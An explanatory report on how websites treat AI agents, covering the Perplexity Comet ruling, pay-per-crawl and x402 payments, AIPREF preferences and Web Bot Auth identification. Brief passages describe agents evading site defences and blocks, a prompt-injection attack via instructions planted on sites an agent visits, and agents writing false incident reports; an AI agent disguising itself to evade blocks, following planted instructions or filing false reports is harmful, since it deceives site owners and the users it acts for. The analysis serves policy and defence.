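Perplexity's preferred precedent, *Meta v. BrandTotal* (2022), was also an imperfect match. In that case, a district court declined to hold a company liable for a browser extension that passively recorded what Facebook had already sent to the user. Perplexity's Assistant also moves around a site.

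The panel also relied on the rule of lenity, under which courts read an ambiguous criminal law in favour of the accused. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, and on Amazon's reading, customers who used Comet to shop might have been helping to commit a crime, which the panel thought Congress was unlikely to have intended. The panel rejected the claim under Californian law for the same basic reason, that the customer was the one accessing Amazon.

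### How far the ruling reaches

The panel ruled only that Amazon was unlikely to win on the evidence so far. It wrote that it was not establishing "a new legal regime governing agentic AI".

The ruling may not protect agents that run on an operator's computers. Suppose two customers each ask an agent to buy the same kettle through their own Amazon accounts. One uses Comet, so the requests come from the customer's laptop. The other uses an agent whose browser runs in the operator's data centre, as ChatGPT's does, so the requests come from the operator's machines. Both customers have given the same permission, but the second operator may have "accessed" Amazon. *Tool or Intruder* (2026), by the law firm Ropes & Gray, advises AI companies that designs in which the user's device contacts the website carry less risk under the CFAA.

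Wu thinks the location of the browser is a poor test, since operators are increasingly moving agents to their own servers. He proposes that courts ask whom the agent was acting for. An operator whose agent follows the user's instructions would normally have the same authorisation as the user. The operator would lose that protection if it used the session for its own purposes, such as collecting data.

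This approach has some precedent. In a 2018 case, the support company Rimini Street had used its own automated tools to download files for Oracle's customers, in a way that Oracle's terms prohibited. The Ninth Circuit held that this did not violate the California law, because the downloading itself was generally permitted. Wu's test would treat the two kettle purchases alike, which seems fairer than the panel's approach. But it would be harder to apply, because the site never sees the user's instructions. A site that suspected an operator of misusing a session might have to sue to find out whether it had.

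An older case suggests that operators can do too much for their users. In comments published with McCarthy (2026), *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls the 2007 case *Ticketmaster v. RMG*. The facts are murky, but as Goldman reads them, RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to grab scarce tickets, and relayed their requests through many IP addresses to avoid blocks. Ticketmaster won on several legal theories. Goldman expects courts to look closely at how much an operator does for its users, and thinks the operator will become responsible past some point that is still undefined.

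The panel also said little about concealment, and it didn't resolve the parties' dispute over whether Perplexity knowingly changed the Assistant's user-agent string after Amazon first blocked it. Wu argues that carrying out a customer's request would not be hacking even if the Assistant were deliberately disguised, because the customer's login remained valid and Amazon objected only to the choice of software.

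Supporters of equal access disagree about whether agents should identify themselves. Perplexity holds that an assistant should be indistinguishable from its user, while both proposals for new rules require agents to declare themselves. Perplexity has a practical reason to resist, since an honest label would have let Amazon block its Assistant. Agent operators are likely to accept labels only if sites give up the power to block at will, and sites are unlikely to give that up while agents are unlabelled. Pattison and colleagues would therefore impose both duties together.

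The ruling concerns computer access laws, so it does not settle claims in contract, trespass or trademark. Smith noted that Amazon can still regulate its customers through its terms of service. A drawback of treating the agent as the customer's tool is that the customer may then be the one who has broken those terms. Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that Amazon had closed any customer's account for using the Assistant.

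### Security, disclosure and customer experience

Amazon's security case was weak in court. It cited researchers who had found risks in Comet, but Perplexity replied that it had since addressed them and that Amazon's own expert couldn't fully reproduce them. Only one of the risks in the expert's declaration involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. The panel accepted that the Assistant might introduce some security risk but found the evidence limited, a judgement that concerned only the evidence on this one product. Under the rules Pattison and colleagues propose, a site with better evidence could restrict an agent before the agent caused any damage.

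Amazon raised a related complaint when it blocked Muse in September 2026, telling reporters that Muse appeared to capture and store customers' credentials. Meta had already announced that Muse "has no visibility into people's passwords or payment methods" and that shared details go into secure storage. Both statements could be true, since software can store a password and enter it on a page without the model reading it. Customers' safety would then depend on how well Meta protects the storage.

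Amazon also objects that Muse doesn't identify itself while browsing. Constantin quotes an Amazon spokesperson, Lara Hendrickson, as saying that shopping agents should "operate openly" and accept a shop's decision not to take part. She compared them to food delivery apps, which take orders for restaurants. Pattison and colleagues agree about openness, but think a shop should need a concrete reason to refuse an agent. The delivery comparison fits a company that advertises a particular shop as part of its service better than it fits a customer's browser, since people don't expect a shop to approve their browser.

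Amazon's remaining complaint is that agents make its store worse to use. It told the court that the Assistant might not choose the best price, delivery method or product, and it has since said that agents bypass the personalised parts of its pages. The panel found this harm rather abstract and doubted how far customers would blame the Assistant, because they had chosen to use it. Some customers may also want to avoid Amazon's recommendations. But Amazon can lose money when a customer returns a bad purchase, and a shop that could show that customers often return what one agent buys would have a stronger complaint.

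### One user with the reach of thousands

Equal access is hardest to defend when an agent does far more than its user would. Bandara and colleagues point out that the web's open access depended partly on each visitor being one person working at human speed. Platforms have told Pattison and colleagues that an agent answering a single request may generate 20 times as much traffic as a person.

The usual reply is that sites can limit request rates instead of banning agents, but they would need to set the limits carefully. Suppose a shop lets each account load 100 pages an hour, which few people would exceed. A customer who visits once a week might open 20 pages. An agent that watches for price drops day and night could load 16,800 pages a week, 840 times as many, without exceeding the limit. A cap of 100 pages a day would reduce that to 35 times as many and would still affect few human shoppers.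 Rate limits can therefore remove most of the excess, though the shop's costs would still rise if many customers had such agents.

Some limits on agents protect a site's volunteers rather than its servers. In March 2026, an agent called TomWikiAssist, built on Anthropic's Claude, began editing Wikipedia and creating new pages. Volunteers spotted it, it identified itself as an AI, and Wikipedia banned it. The volunteers who check new pages can manage a few such agents, but hundreds could overwhelm them. Pattison and colleagues consider the ban compatible with their principles, which allow a site to act against a demonstrated harm.

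Many services also rely on most people not going to much trouble. A restaurant can offer free cancellation because few diners book three tables and choose between them on the night. An agent could do this for every customer who asked. The restaurant could respond by allowing one booking per customer each evening. This would treat people and agents equally, but the limit would also apply to diners who book by hand.

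## The view that websites should decide which agents enter and what they pay

Running a website costs money, and most sites earn it from their visitors. A newspaper shows its readers advertisements or sells them subscriptions, and that income pays for the reporting and the servers. An agent that fetches an article and summarises it for one person uses the same reporting and servers, but nobody sees the advertisements. Publishers, some large retailers and Cloudflare conclude that a site's owner should decide which agents may enter and what they pay, even when an agent is working for someone who could have visited the site directly.

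### The bargain behind free pages

Lohe (2026) writes in *Announcing the Monetization Gateway*, a Cloudflare blog post, that the web has run for 30 years on "trading content for human attention". Under this bargain, search engines copied pages without paying, but they sent site owners readers who might see an advertisement or subscribe. Owners gave their pages away because visits were valuable, and supporters of site control think that doing so does not oblige owners to serve software that replaces the visit.

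Websites can turn away readers who use ad blockers, and some do. Supporters of site control want websites to have the same choice about agents. This is their reply to supporters of equal access, who compare agents to ad blockers because people are already allowed to use ad blockers.

Retailers have less to lose, because they still make money when an agent buys something. But many online shops also charge brands for prominent placement in search results, and they profit from customers' unplanned purchases. An agent may ignore the placements and buy only what it was asked to buy. If it checks 50 shops and buys from one, the other 49 also bear the expense of serving it without making a sale. People compare shops too, but few visit 50, and a shop has a chance to persuade them to buy while they browse.

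### Evidence of lost visits

The clearest evidence concerns AI summaries in search results, not agents. The Pew Research Center tracked the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. When a Google search showed an AI summary, they clicked an ordinary result 8% of the time and a link inside the summary about 1% of the time. When there was no summary, they clicked an ordinary result 15% of the time. Google may show summaries mostly for questions that need little further reading, so the summaries probably didn't cause the whole difference.

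Weiss and colleagues report a larger figure from Cloudflare: human traffic to some of the most heavily crawled categories of website fell by as much as 40% in less than a year. That is the worst case, and they don't separate the effect of AI from other reasons for losing readers.

Supporters of site control most often cite the number of pages a company crawls for each visitor it sends back. Lohe puts this number at between a hundred and tens of thousands for AI crawlers. *Pay Per Crawl*, a glossary entry by the software company inblog based on Cloudflare data, puts it at about 24,000 for Anthropic, 1,300 for OpenAI and 5 for Google's search crawler in the first quarter of 2026.

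These ratios show how little traffic AI companies return, but they don't measure lost readers. If a training crawler fetched every page twice instead of once, its ratio would double, but the site would lose no additional readers. The ratios may also be too high, because a visitor who follows a link from a chatbot's app often arrives with no record of where they came from.

Agents can account for only a small part of the loss so far, since they made up about 0.2% of visitors in the best recent measurement. The argument for controlling them depends mainly on what would happen if they took over much of people's ordinary browsing.

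### The price that would replace a lost reader

Suppose a site has a million human page views a month and earns $10 per thousand views, or $10,000 a month. If 30% of the reading moves to agents, the site loses 300,000 views and $3,000 a month. The price it would have to charge agents to recover that money depends on how many requests they make and how many of those requests are paid for.

| Assumption | Agent requests per month | Requests that pay | Price needed per paid request |
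|---|---|---|---|
| One request replaces one human view | 300,000 | 300,000 | 1 cent |
| One request replaces three human views | 100,000 | 100,000 | 3 cents |
| Agents make three requests for each lost view | 900,000 | 900,000 | 0.33 cents |
| One request replaces one view, but only a tenth pay | 300,000 | 30,000 | 10 cents |

In general, the price is R × v ÷ (1,000 × s), where R is the site's income per thousand human views, v is the number of human views that each agent request replaces, and s is the share of requests that pay. The price doesn't depend on the share of reading that moves to agents, because if 60% moved instead of 30%, both the loss and the number of requests to charge for would double.

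About a cent seems affordable for an agent doing something useful. Ten cents is harder to charge, especially for news that a rival site offers free. The site's income therefore depends heavily on how many agents pay.

A charge of a cent per fetch would recover almost nothing from training crawlers, because a crawler may fetch a page once and the model may then draw on it in millions of answers. Cloudflare's *Pay Per Use* (2026) describes a separate scheme for such uses, which is in beta. AI companies report when they use a publisher's content, and Cloudflare bills them and pays the publisher. Southern (2026) points out in *Cloudflare Moves Monetization Gateway & Pay Per Use Into Beta* that the scheme pays only for uses that AI companies declare, so publishers have to trust those reports.

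### Blocking by default

A site can't charge bots for pages they can read for free, so most payment schemes start by blocking them. In July 2025 Cloudflare began blocking AI training crawlers on all new domains unless the owner chose otherwise. A year later it announced that it would block training bots by default from pages with ads, starting on 15 September 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Cloudflare gives AI crawlers a September deadline to pay up*). The default matters because many owners of small sites probably never change it.

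Cloudflare argues that blocking gives publishers bargaining power by making their content scarce. Weiss and colleagues count more than 50 agreements between publishers and AI companies since 2023. But the count begins two years before blocking became the default, so default blocking can explain only some of the agreements. Weiss and colleagues also concede that licensing is unlikely to replace all the income publishers have lost. Most deals are still negotiated individually, which suits large newspapers better than local ones.

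These defaults are for training crawlers. Blocking a customer's agent is riskier, because the site may lose the customer as well.

### Preferences that nobody has to follow

A site can use robots.txt to ask a crawler not to fetch a page, but not to allow the fetch and restrict what happens to the content afterwards. In early 2025 the IETF set up a working group called AI Preferences (AIPREF) to fill this gap.

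The group has two main drafts. *A Vocabulary For Expressing AI Usage Preferences* (Keller and Thomson, 2026) lets a site allow or disallow two uses, AI training and search. A site that allows search but not training would write "train-ai=n, search=y". If a page comes with conflicting preferences, the more restrictive one applies. *Associating AI Usage Preferences with Content in HTTP* (Illyes and Thomson, 2026) lets a site put these preferences in robots.txt or in the headers it sends with each page.

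AIPREF only communicates preferences. Keller and Thomson state that whoever receives a preference "has a choice whether to follow" it, and that preferences are not a security mechanism. The standard also doesn't authenticate crawlers or check whether they complied (Flanagan, 2026, *W3C, IETF, and the Emerging Shape of AI Standards*). However, most of the largest American and European AI companies have signed an EU code of practice that commits them to respect machine-readable preferences.

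The vocabulary barely covers agents. Its search category is for services that direct people to a page, and it excludes summaries. An agent that reads a page to answer a question or fill in a form is usually doing neither training nor search, so a site has no agreed way to object. The group has tried to define a broader category for such uses, but *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) describes those discussions as contentious and unfinished. An earlier attempt to finalise the drafts failed to reach consensus, according to the IETF's *Session Summary* (2026), and there is still no consensus on the August versions.

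On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a simpler way for websites to signal their preferences on AI training. A site now has to name every AI crawler it wants to refuse and keep the list up to date. *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, by Anthropic's Kelley, proposes a single robots.txt entry for AI training that applies to every participating crawler. The proposal has no formal standing at the IETF, but Cooper thinks it may become the standard anyway because all four companies have committed to supporting it by 2027. The signal remains voluntary, as OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* also states, and it does not cover agents.

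### Pay per crawl, message by message

The web's designers reserved a code for payments in the 1990s. When a browser requests a page, the server's reply starts with a number, such as 200 for success or 404 for a missing page. The number 402 means "Payment Required", and for decades almost nobody used it. Cloudflare's *Introducing pay per crawl* (2025) revived it. For each crawler, the site's owner chooses whether to allow it free, charge it or block it. With the one-cent price in Cloudflare's *Crawl pages*, an exchange goes like this:

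1. The crawler requests an article and signs the request cryptographically, so that another bot can't run up charges in its name.
2. Cloudflare replies for the site with code 402 and the line "crawler-price: USD 0.01".
3. The crawler repeats the request and adds "crawler-exact-price: USD 0.01" to accept the price.
4. Cloudflare checks the signature and the price, then sends the article with code 200 and the line "crawler-charged: USD 0.01".
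5. Cloudflare later adds up the charges, bills the crawler's operator and pays the publisher.

A crawler can skip the first refusal by stating a maximum price at the start. If it offers up to five cents for a one-cent page, it pays one cent. If the page costs more than its maximum, it gets a 402 response with the price and can then decide whether to pay it.

Both the site and the crawler need an account with Cloudflare. A crawler without one can't pay, so charging it has the same effect as blocking it. The first version of the system also allowed only one price for a whole site, so an old press release cost as much as a long investigation.

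### Payment without an account

A newer protocol, x402, lets an agent pay a site it has never dealt with. It uses stablecoins, digital tokens whose value is tied to a currency such as the dollar. A payment has five steps:

1. The agent requests a page, a dataset or a tool.
2. The server replies with code 402 and payment instructions, including the price and the address that should receive the money.
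3. The agent's wallet signs an authorisation for that amount, and the agent repeats the request with the authorisation attached.
4. A service called a facilitator checks the authorisation and submits it to a blockchain, the shared ledger that records the transfer. The facilitator never holds the money.
5. The server confirms the payment and sends what the agent asked for.

Card fees are too high for such small payments. A typical card processor charges 2.9% plus 30 cents (Jin, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *The Web4 Agent Economy*), so the fee on a one-cent page would be 30 times the price. With x402, a seller can charge a tenth of a cent. The agent can also authorise a maximum and pay only for what it uses, which helps when the amount of work a request will take isn't known in advance.

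A site can charge crawlers and still let people in for free. Cloudflare's *Charge for HTTP content* describes a setup that does this with Cloudflare's bot detection, so an agent that passes for a person would also get in for free.

### Sales so far

Jin and colleagues measured x402 payments on Base, one of the main blockchains that carry them. Over 30 days to early August 2026, they counted 11.64 million payments worth about $639,000, an average of 5.5 cents each. The payments went from 16,892 buyers to 84,314 sellers, so the average seller took in about $7.60 for the month. To replace its lost $3,000, the site in the example above would need to earn as much as about 400 average sellers.

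The count leaves out other blockchains and currencies, so the real total was higher. But it includes every kind of x402 sale, and many sellers probably offer data or software tools rather than articles, so publishers' share could be very small.

Cloudflare's payment system for agents, the Monetization Gateway, was in closed beta in October 2026. Cloudflare names Stocktwits, a social network for investors, and the AI company Ceramic.ai among the early sellers. Sellers offer access to AI models, APIs and MCP tools. Software companies already charged for these by the request, so sales through the gateway are weak evidence of whether agents will pay to read the news. Cloudflare doesn't appear to have published revenue figures for pay per crawl.

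AI companies may be more willing to pay for information that saves them work. OpenAI pays for hints about when pages have changed, according to Cloudflare's chief executive in *Cloudflare CEO Likens AI Agent Optimization To A New Version Of SEO* (Southern, 2026). Its crawler can then skip unchanged pages, so sites have fewer requests to serve. Sites might also charge an agent less if it explains why it is visiting.

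### Contract and trespass

Site owners can also sue. In *eBay v. Bidder's Edge* (2000), a federal court in California ordered Bidder's Edge to stop crawling eBay. The company let people compare listings from several auction sites, much as a shopping agent might today, and queried eBay about 100,000 times a day. After licensing talks failed, eBay told the company to stop and blocked its IP addresses, but Bidder's Edge kept crawling through proxy servers.

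The court relied on trespass to chattels, an old rule against interfering with someone's movable property, in this case eBay's servers. By eBay's own figures, the crawling made up at most 1.53% of the requests its servers received. The judge thought that was enough, because other companies would probably do the same if Bidder's Edge were allowed to continue. The same reasoning would help sites in a dispute over agents, because each agent adds a tiny load but many together could add a large one.

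California's Supreme Court made such claims harder in *Intel v. Hamidi* (2003). A former employee had sent emails criticizing Intel to thousands of its staff, and the court rejected Intel's claim because the emails hadn't damaged its computers or impaired how they worked. A site would need evidence that agents strain its servers or threaten to. Few sites are likely to have such evidence while agents are so rare, although some could show that crawlers strain their servers.

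A website can sue for breach of contract without showing harm to its server, but it must show that the visitor accepted its terms. In *Register.com v. Verio* (2004), a federal appeals court held Verio to terms that appeared with every search result, because Verio came back daily and knew about them. In LinkedIn's dispute with the data company hiQ, the Ninth Circuit held that copying public profiles was probably not hacking, but a lower court later found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment in 2022.

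Sites have had less success in court when the visitor had not logged in. In *Meta v. Bright Data* (2024), a judge held that Meta's terms didn't forbid a company from collecting public data while logged out. The same year, another judge dismissed the social network X's first complaint against Bright Data, largely because X was using contract law to claim rights that copyright law doesn't give it over its users' public posts.

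Sites therefore have the strongest legal position when they require a login, because each user has agreed to their terms. Amazon now relies on contract law against Perplexity. A newspaper whose pages are open to anyone has a weaker claim. A clear notice in robots.txt could help it show that an agent's operator knew the newspaper's terms, but a court may not treat knowing the terms as agreeing to them.

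### Agents that hide and crawlers that mix purposes

Operators can easily avoid a charge if the site can't recognise their agents, and two of the agents that Fayolle and colleagues tested got past every defence. Charging may even make agents harder to recognise, because it gives operators a reason to remove labels that some of them now attach voluntarily.

Supporters of charging reply that they don't need to catch everyone. A few large companies, led by Meta, send most of the measured agent traffic, and these companies have known addresses and money to lose in court. Operators will also pay if paying is cheaper than hiding, since proxies and lawsuits cost money. This is a fair reply as long as prices stay low. In the last row of the table, nine in ten agents pay nothing, so the site needs ten cents from each one that pays, and that price would encourage more agents to hide.

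Google is harder for publishers to block or charge. It accounts for about 88% of referral traffic, according to Weiss and colleagues, and it uses one crawler for both search and AI features. A publisher that blocks or charges this crawler could lose most of its visitors from search. Most other leading AI companies use separate crawlers for search and training, so a publisher can refuse one and admit the other. Weiss and colleagues estimate that Google's single crawler gives it access to about twice as much information as those companies get.

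The shared training signal helps a little. According to *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026), Google will also apply it to grounding in Gemini, the use of current pages to support an answer. But there is no equivalent signal for search. Cooper finds this notable because Google and Microsoft have almost the whole search market between them and could have made it simple for a site to accept search and refuse training. Cloudflare wants mixed-use crawlers gone by mid-2027, but it can't force Google to split its crawler unless many site owners are willing to risk their place in search results.

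### Small developers and researchers

Collecting a million pages at one cent each costs $10,000. A large AI company would hardly notice, but many university researchers and new companies couldn't afford it. If Google keeps its free access through search, charging others could also protect it from new competitors.

Owners can reply that they are free to admit anyone without charge, and x402 lets a small buyer pay for ten pages without negotiating a licence. But an exemption only helps researchers whom the owner has heard of, and a student studying 20,000 websites can't write to every owner. A common exemption for research would help more, though someone would have to decide who counts as a researcher and stop commercial scrapers from posing as researchers.

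Blind and disabled people who browse through an agent could also have to pay for pages that others read free. Participants in the IETF's AIPREF group have raised the effect of preferences on assistive technology. According to the IETF's minutes from March 2026, the reply was that the group is writing "not a legal framework - just a preferences framework", which leaves each site to deal with the problem.

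### Cloudflare's place in the middle

Giving control to websites could give much of it to the companies that sit between them and their visitors. Cloudflare's network serves 36% of the most visited sites, and nearly 80% of leading AI companies are also its customers. For many sites, Cloudflare sets the default access rules, decides which visitors count as bots, registers the crawlers and collects the payments. It also plans to offer wallets for agents, so it could serve both the buyer and the seller in the same transaction. If it misclassified a new company's agent, that agent could lose access to a large part of the web at once, without any site owner deciding to block it.

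Cloudflare argues in its defence that owners can change the settings and that a small publisher cannot bargain effectively with Google or OpenAI on its own. Both points are true, and a publisher that dislikes Cloudflare can move to a competitor such as Akamai or Fastly. However, moving is less attractive if the paying crawlers are all registered with Cloudflare.

The choice of payment system could greatly affect how much a site depends on Cloudflare. Pay per crawl works only between Cloudflare's customers. x402 is an open protocol that more than 25 companies back, and Cloudflare's documentation lists several facilitators, including a public one run by the cryptocurrency company Coinbase. A site could accept x402 payments without using Cloudflare, but it would need its own way to tell which visitors are agents.

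## The view that agents should be identifiable and someone should answer for them

If an agent books 30 hotel rooms that nobody wanted, the hotel needs to find someone who will put things right. The hotel can't sue the agent, because software has no legal identity, and it may not know who sent the agent. Supporters of identification want agents to have something like a car's number plate, which lets others trace the car to someone responsible for it.

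People can hold this view whether they think sites must admit agents or think sites may charge them. Pattison and colleagues would require agents to identify themselves in return for access. Amazon blocks some shopping agents, but it also wants them to operate openly.

### Why good training isn't enough

Chan and colleagues make the fullest case for this view. They compare agents to drivers, who are safer with lessons but also need roads with traffic lights, emergency lanes and speed cameras. Much safety research on agents resembles driving lessons because it tries to change how the model itself behaves. Chan and colleagues argue that agents also need infrastructure, meaning shared systems outside the agent that attribute its actions, shape its dealings with others, and detect and remedy harm.

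A shop can't inspect an unfamiliar agent's training, and doing so wouldn't show whose instructions the agent is following, since the same model may work for an honest customer in one session and a fraudster in the next. Some of the proposed infrastructure therefore applies to an agent instance, which is a model together with one user's tools, memory and history.

Infrastructure for identifying agents doesn't replace training them, because identification can't directly prevent harm. It mostly helps after something has gone wrong, or by giving users and operators a reason to be careful.

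### Linking an agent to someone responsible

The first function is attribution. Its most basic tool is identity binding, which means checking the identity of a person or company and linking it to an agent or its actions. A trusted intermediary could keep the link private and release the name only in defined circumstances, as internet providers do in criminal investigations. An agent could also show a site that a real person is responsible for the agent without revealing who.

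Binding an agent's actions to an identity makes it harder for one person to pose as many. Chan and colleagues give the example of someone who defrauded Spotify of millions of dollars by generating music and streaming it from fake accounts. Binding could also provide evidence that an agent made a contract for a particular principal. Tying every mouse click to an identity is probably infeasible, so a system might record groups of actions instead, such as all the steps in a booking.

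Certification adds claims about how an agent works. A certificate might state which tools the agent can use, whether a person reviews its actions, or whether it deletes confidential information after a negotiation. Some claims would be useful but no one can verify them, such as a promise that an agent will never break a safety rule.

Certifiers may also fail to check the claims they could verify. TRUSTe sold privacy certificates to websites but often did none of the checks it advertised. As Chan and colleagues recount, a 2009 study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without one, perhaps because dubious sites had the most to gain from being certified. Certificates for agents could become similarly unreliable unless someone oversees the certifiers.

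An agent ID is a unique identifier for one instance of an agent, like the tail number on an aircraft. Other parties could use it to look up the agent's certificates and, where appropriate, the identity bound to it. IDs would be especially useful when an agent splits a task among sub-agents, because investigators could link each sub-agent back to the agent that created it. Investigators could also use IDs to connect incidents at different sites that look minor separately.

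The same link can help an attacker. Someone who learned which ID belonged to a wealthy user, and which sites that user's agent visited, could plant instructions on those sites for the agent to follow, an attack known as prompt injection.

### Stopping and undoing an agent's actions

The second function is to shape an agent's interactions while it works. An oversight layer monitors the agent and lets someone step in, for instance by holding a bank transfer until the user approves it. If approval requests come too often, people may approve them without reading. AI companies also have mixed incentives to offer this control, since users who can easily restrict purchases or advertisements may be less profitable.

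Chan and colleagues also propose agent channels, which are separate entrances for agents. If malicious instructions began to spread from agent to agent, a site could close that entrance and keep serving people. Other proposals would help agents communicate and make binding commitments to one another.

The third function is to respond to harm. Incident reporting systems would collect accounts of what went wrong, including from other agents. These reports could be the only warning about an agent running on someone's home computer, where no company monitors it. But agents can also write convincing false reports, which the system would need to filter out.

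Rollback means reversing an action, as banks do with fraudulent payments. It can't undo physical harm, and merchants may resist it because it would make demand harder to predict. It can also make users careless, since they have less reason to supervise an agent if they can cancel anything it does. Chan and colleagues suggest handling this as insurers do, by making the user pay a premium or part of the cost.

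Oversight and rollback are useful even if few companies adopt them, but IDs need common standards because they are only useful if the sites that agents visit can recognise them. The most developed standard lets an operator sign its agents' requests.

### How Web Bot Auth works

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, describe the standard known as Web Bot Auth. Thibault Meunier works at Cloudflare and Sandor Major at Google, and in September 2026 their text became a working group draft at the IETF. It relies on a pair of matching keys. The operator uses a private key to create signatures and keeps it secret, while anyone can use the public key to check them. A typical exchange works as follows:

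1. The operator creates a key pair and publishes the public key in a directory at a standard address on its own website.
2. When an agent needs a page, its software adds a Signature-Agent header to the request, which gives the operator's address.
3. The software lists the parts of the request that it will sign, adds a creation time and an expiry time, and signs them all with the private key.
4. The site reads the address and fetches the directory, unless it already has a recent copy.
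5. The site picks the matching public key and checks the signature against the request it received. If anyone has changed a signed part, the check fails.
6. The site decides what to do with the request under its own rules.

A CDN can do the checking for the site. A simplified request to book a hotel room might look like this:

```
POST /bookings
Host: hotel.example
Signature-Agent: "https://operator.example"
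Signature-Input: ("@method" "@authority" "@path" "signature-agent");
    created=1796472000; expires=1796472300;
    nonce="k3Zq81"; keyid="7Hf2"; tag="web-bot-auth"
Signature: mX9cT4...
```

The quoted names in the Signature-Input line list the signed parts of the request: its type, the hotel's domain, the path "/bookings" and the operator's address. The times are in seconds, so this signature lasts five minutes. The hotel uses the key ID to find the right public key.

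A signature's expiry time limits how long someone who copies a signed request can reuse it. Meunier and Major recommend a maximum of 24 hours. The signature on the request that Willison captured from ChatGPT's agent in August 2025 was valid for one hour. It also included a nonce, a one-time random value that the draft doesn't require. A site that records the nonces it receives can detect a repeated request.

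Operators also choose how much of a request to sign. If they sign only the site's domain, someone who copies the signature can use it for any other page on that site until it expires. Even the signature in the example doesn't cover the dates or the guest's name, which are in the body of the request. To cover them, the operator would have to add a digest, a short code calculated from the body, and sign that too.

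If a thief steals the private key, the operator can remove the matching public key from its directory. The draft has no faster way to cancel a key, so sites with a saved copy of the directory will accept the thief's signatures until they refresh it. The draft's sample directory lets sites keep a copy for a day.

### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone with the private key matching a public key published at operator.example signed those parts of the request. This makes impersonation much harder, because a scraper's owner would have to steal OpenAI's private key to pass as ChatGPT, rather than just copy its name.

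The signature doesn't prove that the operator is honest. Anyone can register a domain and publish a key there, and an operator with a bad reputation can abandon its domain for a new one. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because the system is for honest operators that want sites to recognise them. The signature also doesn't prove that an AI model is involved, since an ordinary script can use an agent's credentials, as *Proof-of-Agentness* (2026) points out.

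A Web Bot Auth signature identifies the company behind an agent, but it doesn't identify the user or show that the user agreed to anything. The keys that Cloudflare lists for ChatGPT's agent, for example, belong to OpenAI, whichever user is directing it. A hotel that blocks OpenAI's signature because of one abusive user therefore also blocks everyone else who books through ChatGPT.

*Registry and Signature Agent card for Web bot auth* (Guerreiro, Kirazci and Meunier, 2026) proposes a file in which an operator tells sites its agent's identity, its purpose and how many requests to expect. This resembles the agent ID that Chan and colleagues propose, but it describes the whole service instead of one user's instance, and the operator writes it. An independent certifier would still have to check the claims.

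### Delegated credentials

Web Bot Auth leaves delegation to other standards, of which OAuth is the most widely used. Typically, the user signs in to the hotel's site, which lists the permissions the agent has requested and asks the user to approve them. The hotel then issues a token, a string of characters that the agent attaches to its requests. The token might expire after an hour and let the agent view and make bookings but not change the user's password.

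A service can check an agent's operator and user separately. In *IP egress ranges*, OpenAI tells developers whose apps connect to ChatGPT to use mutual TLS to confirm that ChatGPT is calling. In mutual TLS, both ends of a connection present certificates. It says apps that need to know who the user is should also use OAuth.

An OAuth token shows that an account holder gave the agent certain powers, but not that they wanted a particular action. For example, a token that lets an agent book hotel rooms may let it book 30. Narrower permission, such as permission to book one room for up to $200, would be better evidence of consent. Payment mandates apply this idea to purchases. Many tokens also work for anyone who holds them, so someone who steals one can act as the agent until the token expires or the service cancels it.

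Another limit, according to Chan and colleagues, is that a hotel's token can't link an agent's behaviour there to its behaviour at an airline, or link a sub-agent to the agent that created it. OAuth also doesn't help much when an agent works in a browser where the user has already signed in, because the user doesn't separately authorise the agent.

Some proposals would include information about delegation in ordinary page requests. Bandara and colleagues suggest a header containing a token that connects the agent to a user's existing credentials without exposing the user's identity. A newspaper could then confirm that the agent is acting for a subscriber without learning which one. In February 2026, Pauly asked the IETF's HTTP working group whether to adopt a more general header for signing keys. The options for this header range from an anonymous key to a token that delegates authority.

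### Tracing the 30 hotel rooms

Suppose Maria asks an agent to book one hotel room. The confirmation page fails to load, so the agent keeps retrying until it has made 30 bookings. The hotel turns other guests away and loses money when nobody arrives. The table shows how the hotel could trace the bookings if the operator signs requests and the hotel uses OAuth.

| Record | What it shows | Why the trail might end there |
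|---|---|---|
| The hotel's log of signed requests | All 30 came from operator.example | The agent didn't sign, or the hotel kept no log |
| The OAuth token | Maria's account allowed the agent to make bookings | The hotel takes bookings without an account, or a thief used the token |
| The operator's record of the session | Maria asked for one room, and the agent repeated the booking after an error | The operator deleted the record or refuses to share it |
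| The operator's customer file | Maria's name and payment details | The customer gave a false name |

If every link works, the hotel can contact the operator that evening. The operator can stop the instance, and a rollback system could cancel 29 of the bookings before other guests go elsewhere. With an ID for Maria's instance, the hotel could block that instance without blocking the operator's other customers.

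A court could use the trail to rule on the facts, but the trail doesn't settle who should pay. Maria chose the agent, the operator built it, and the hotel's own system accepted 30 identical bookings. Chan and colleagues acknowledge that identity binding leaves open how to divide liability.

Hotel bookings are an easy case for identification because hotels usually ask for a name and a payment card. Identification would add more where a site normally learns nothing about its visitors, such as when an agent overloads a site by fetching thousands of pages. People also object to identification most in these cases.

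### Doubts at the IETF

The IETF set up a working group on Web Bot Auth in October 2025. *WG Action* (2025) lists AI agents among the clients the group covers, but puts authenticating end users and tracking bots' reputations out of scope. The group was due to submit its main standards for approval by April 2026.

Twelve days after the announcement, the group met in Montreal, and several participants questioned why it existed. According to the IETF's minutes (2025), the chairs skipped the detailed proposals to discuss what problem the group was trying to solve. One chair, David Schinazi, acknowledged that many people in the room disagreed with the charter.

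Eric Rescorla, who wrote the TLS 1.3 standard for encrypting web connections, wanted to protect anonymous browsing. He thought the group should ask how to protect sites from bots that send too much traffic, instead of how to tell one bot from another. Daniel Gillmor gave the example of a bot from Consumer Reports, a product-testing organisation, that checks what prices an anonymous shopper would see. If the bot has to identify itself, a shop can block it or show it better prices. Public agencies could also block bots that monitor police activity, and landlords could block those that look for discrimination.

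Some of this discrimination is detectable. *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web* (2026) presents a tool for measuring what sites serve to automated readers. Researchers could use such a tool to request the same page with and without a signature and compare the prices. This check works only while sites still admit unsigned visitors.

Signatures could also make surveillance easier, especially of people who run their own agents. ChatGPT's users share OpenAI's keys, so a signature doesn't distinguish one of them from another. But if a programmer runs an agent at home and signs with a personal domain, every signed visit points to that programmer, and sites that compare their logs could track them across the web. Meunier and Major warn against tying keys to individuals, but an agent's only user can't easily avoid it.

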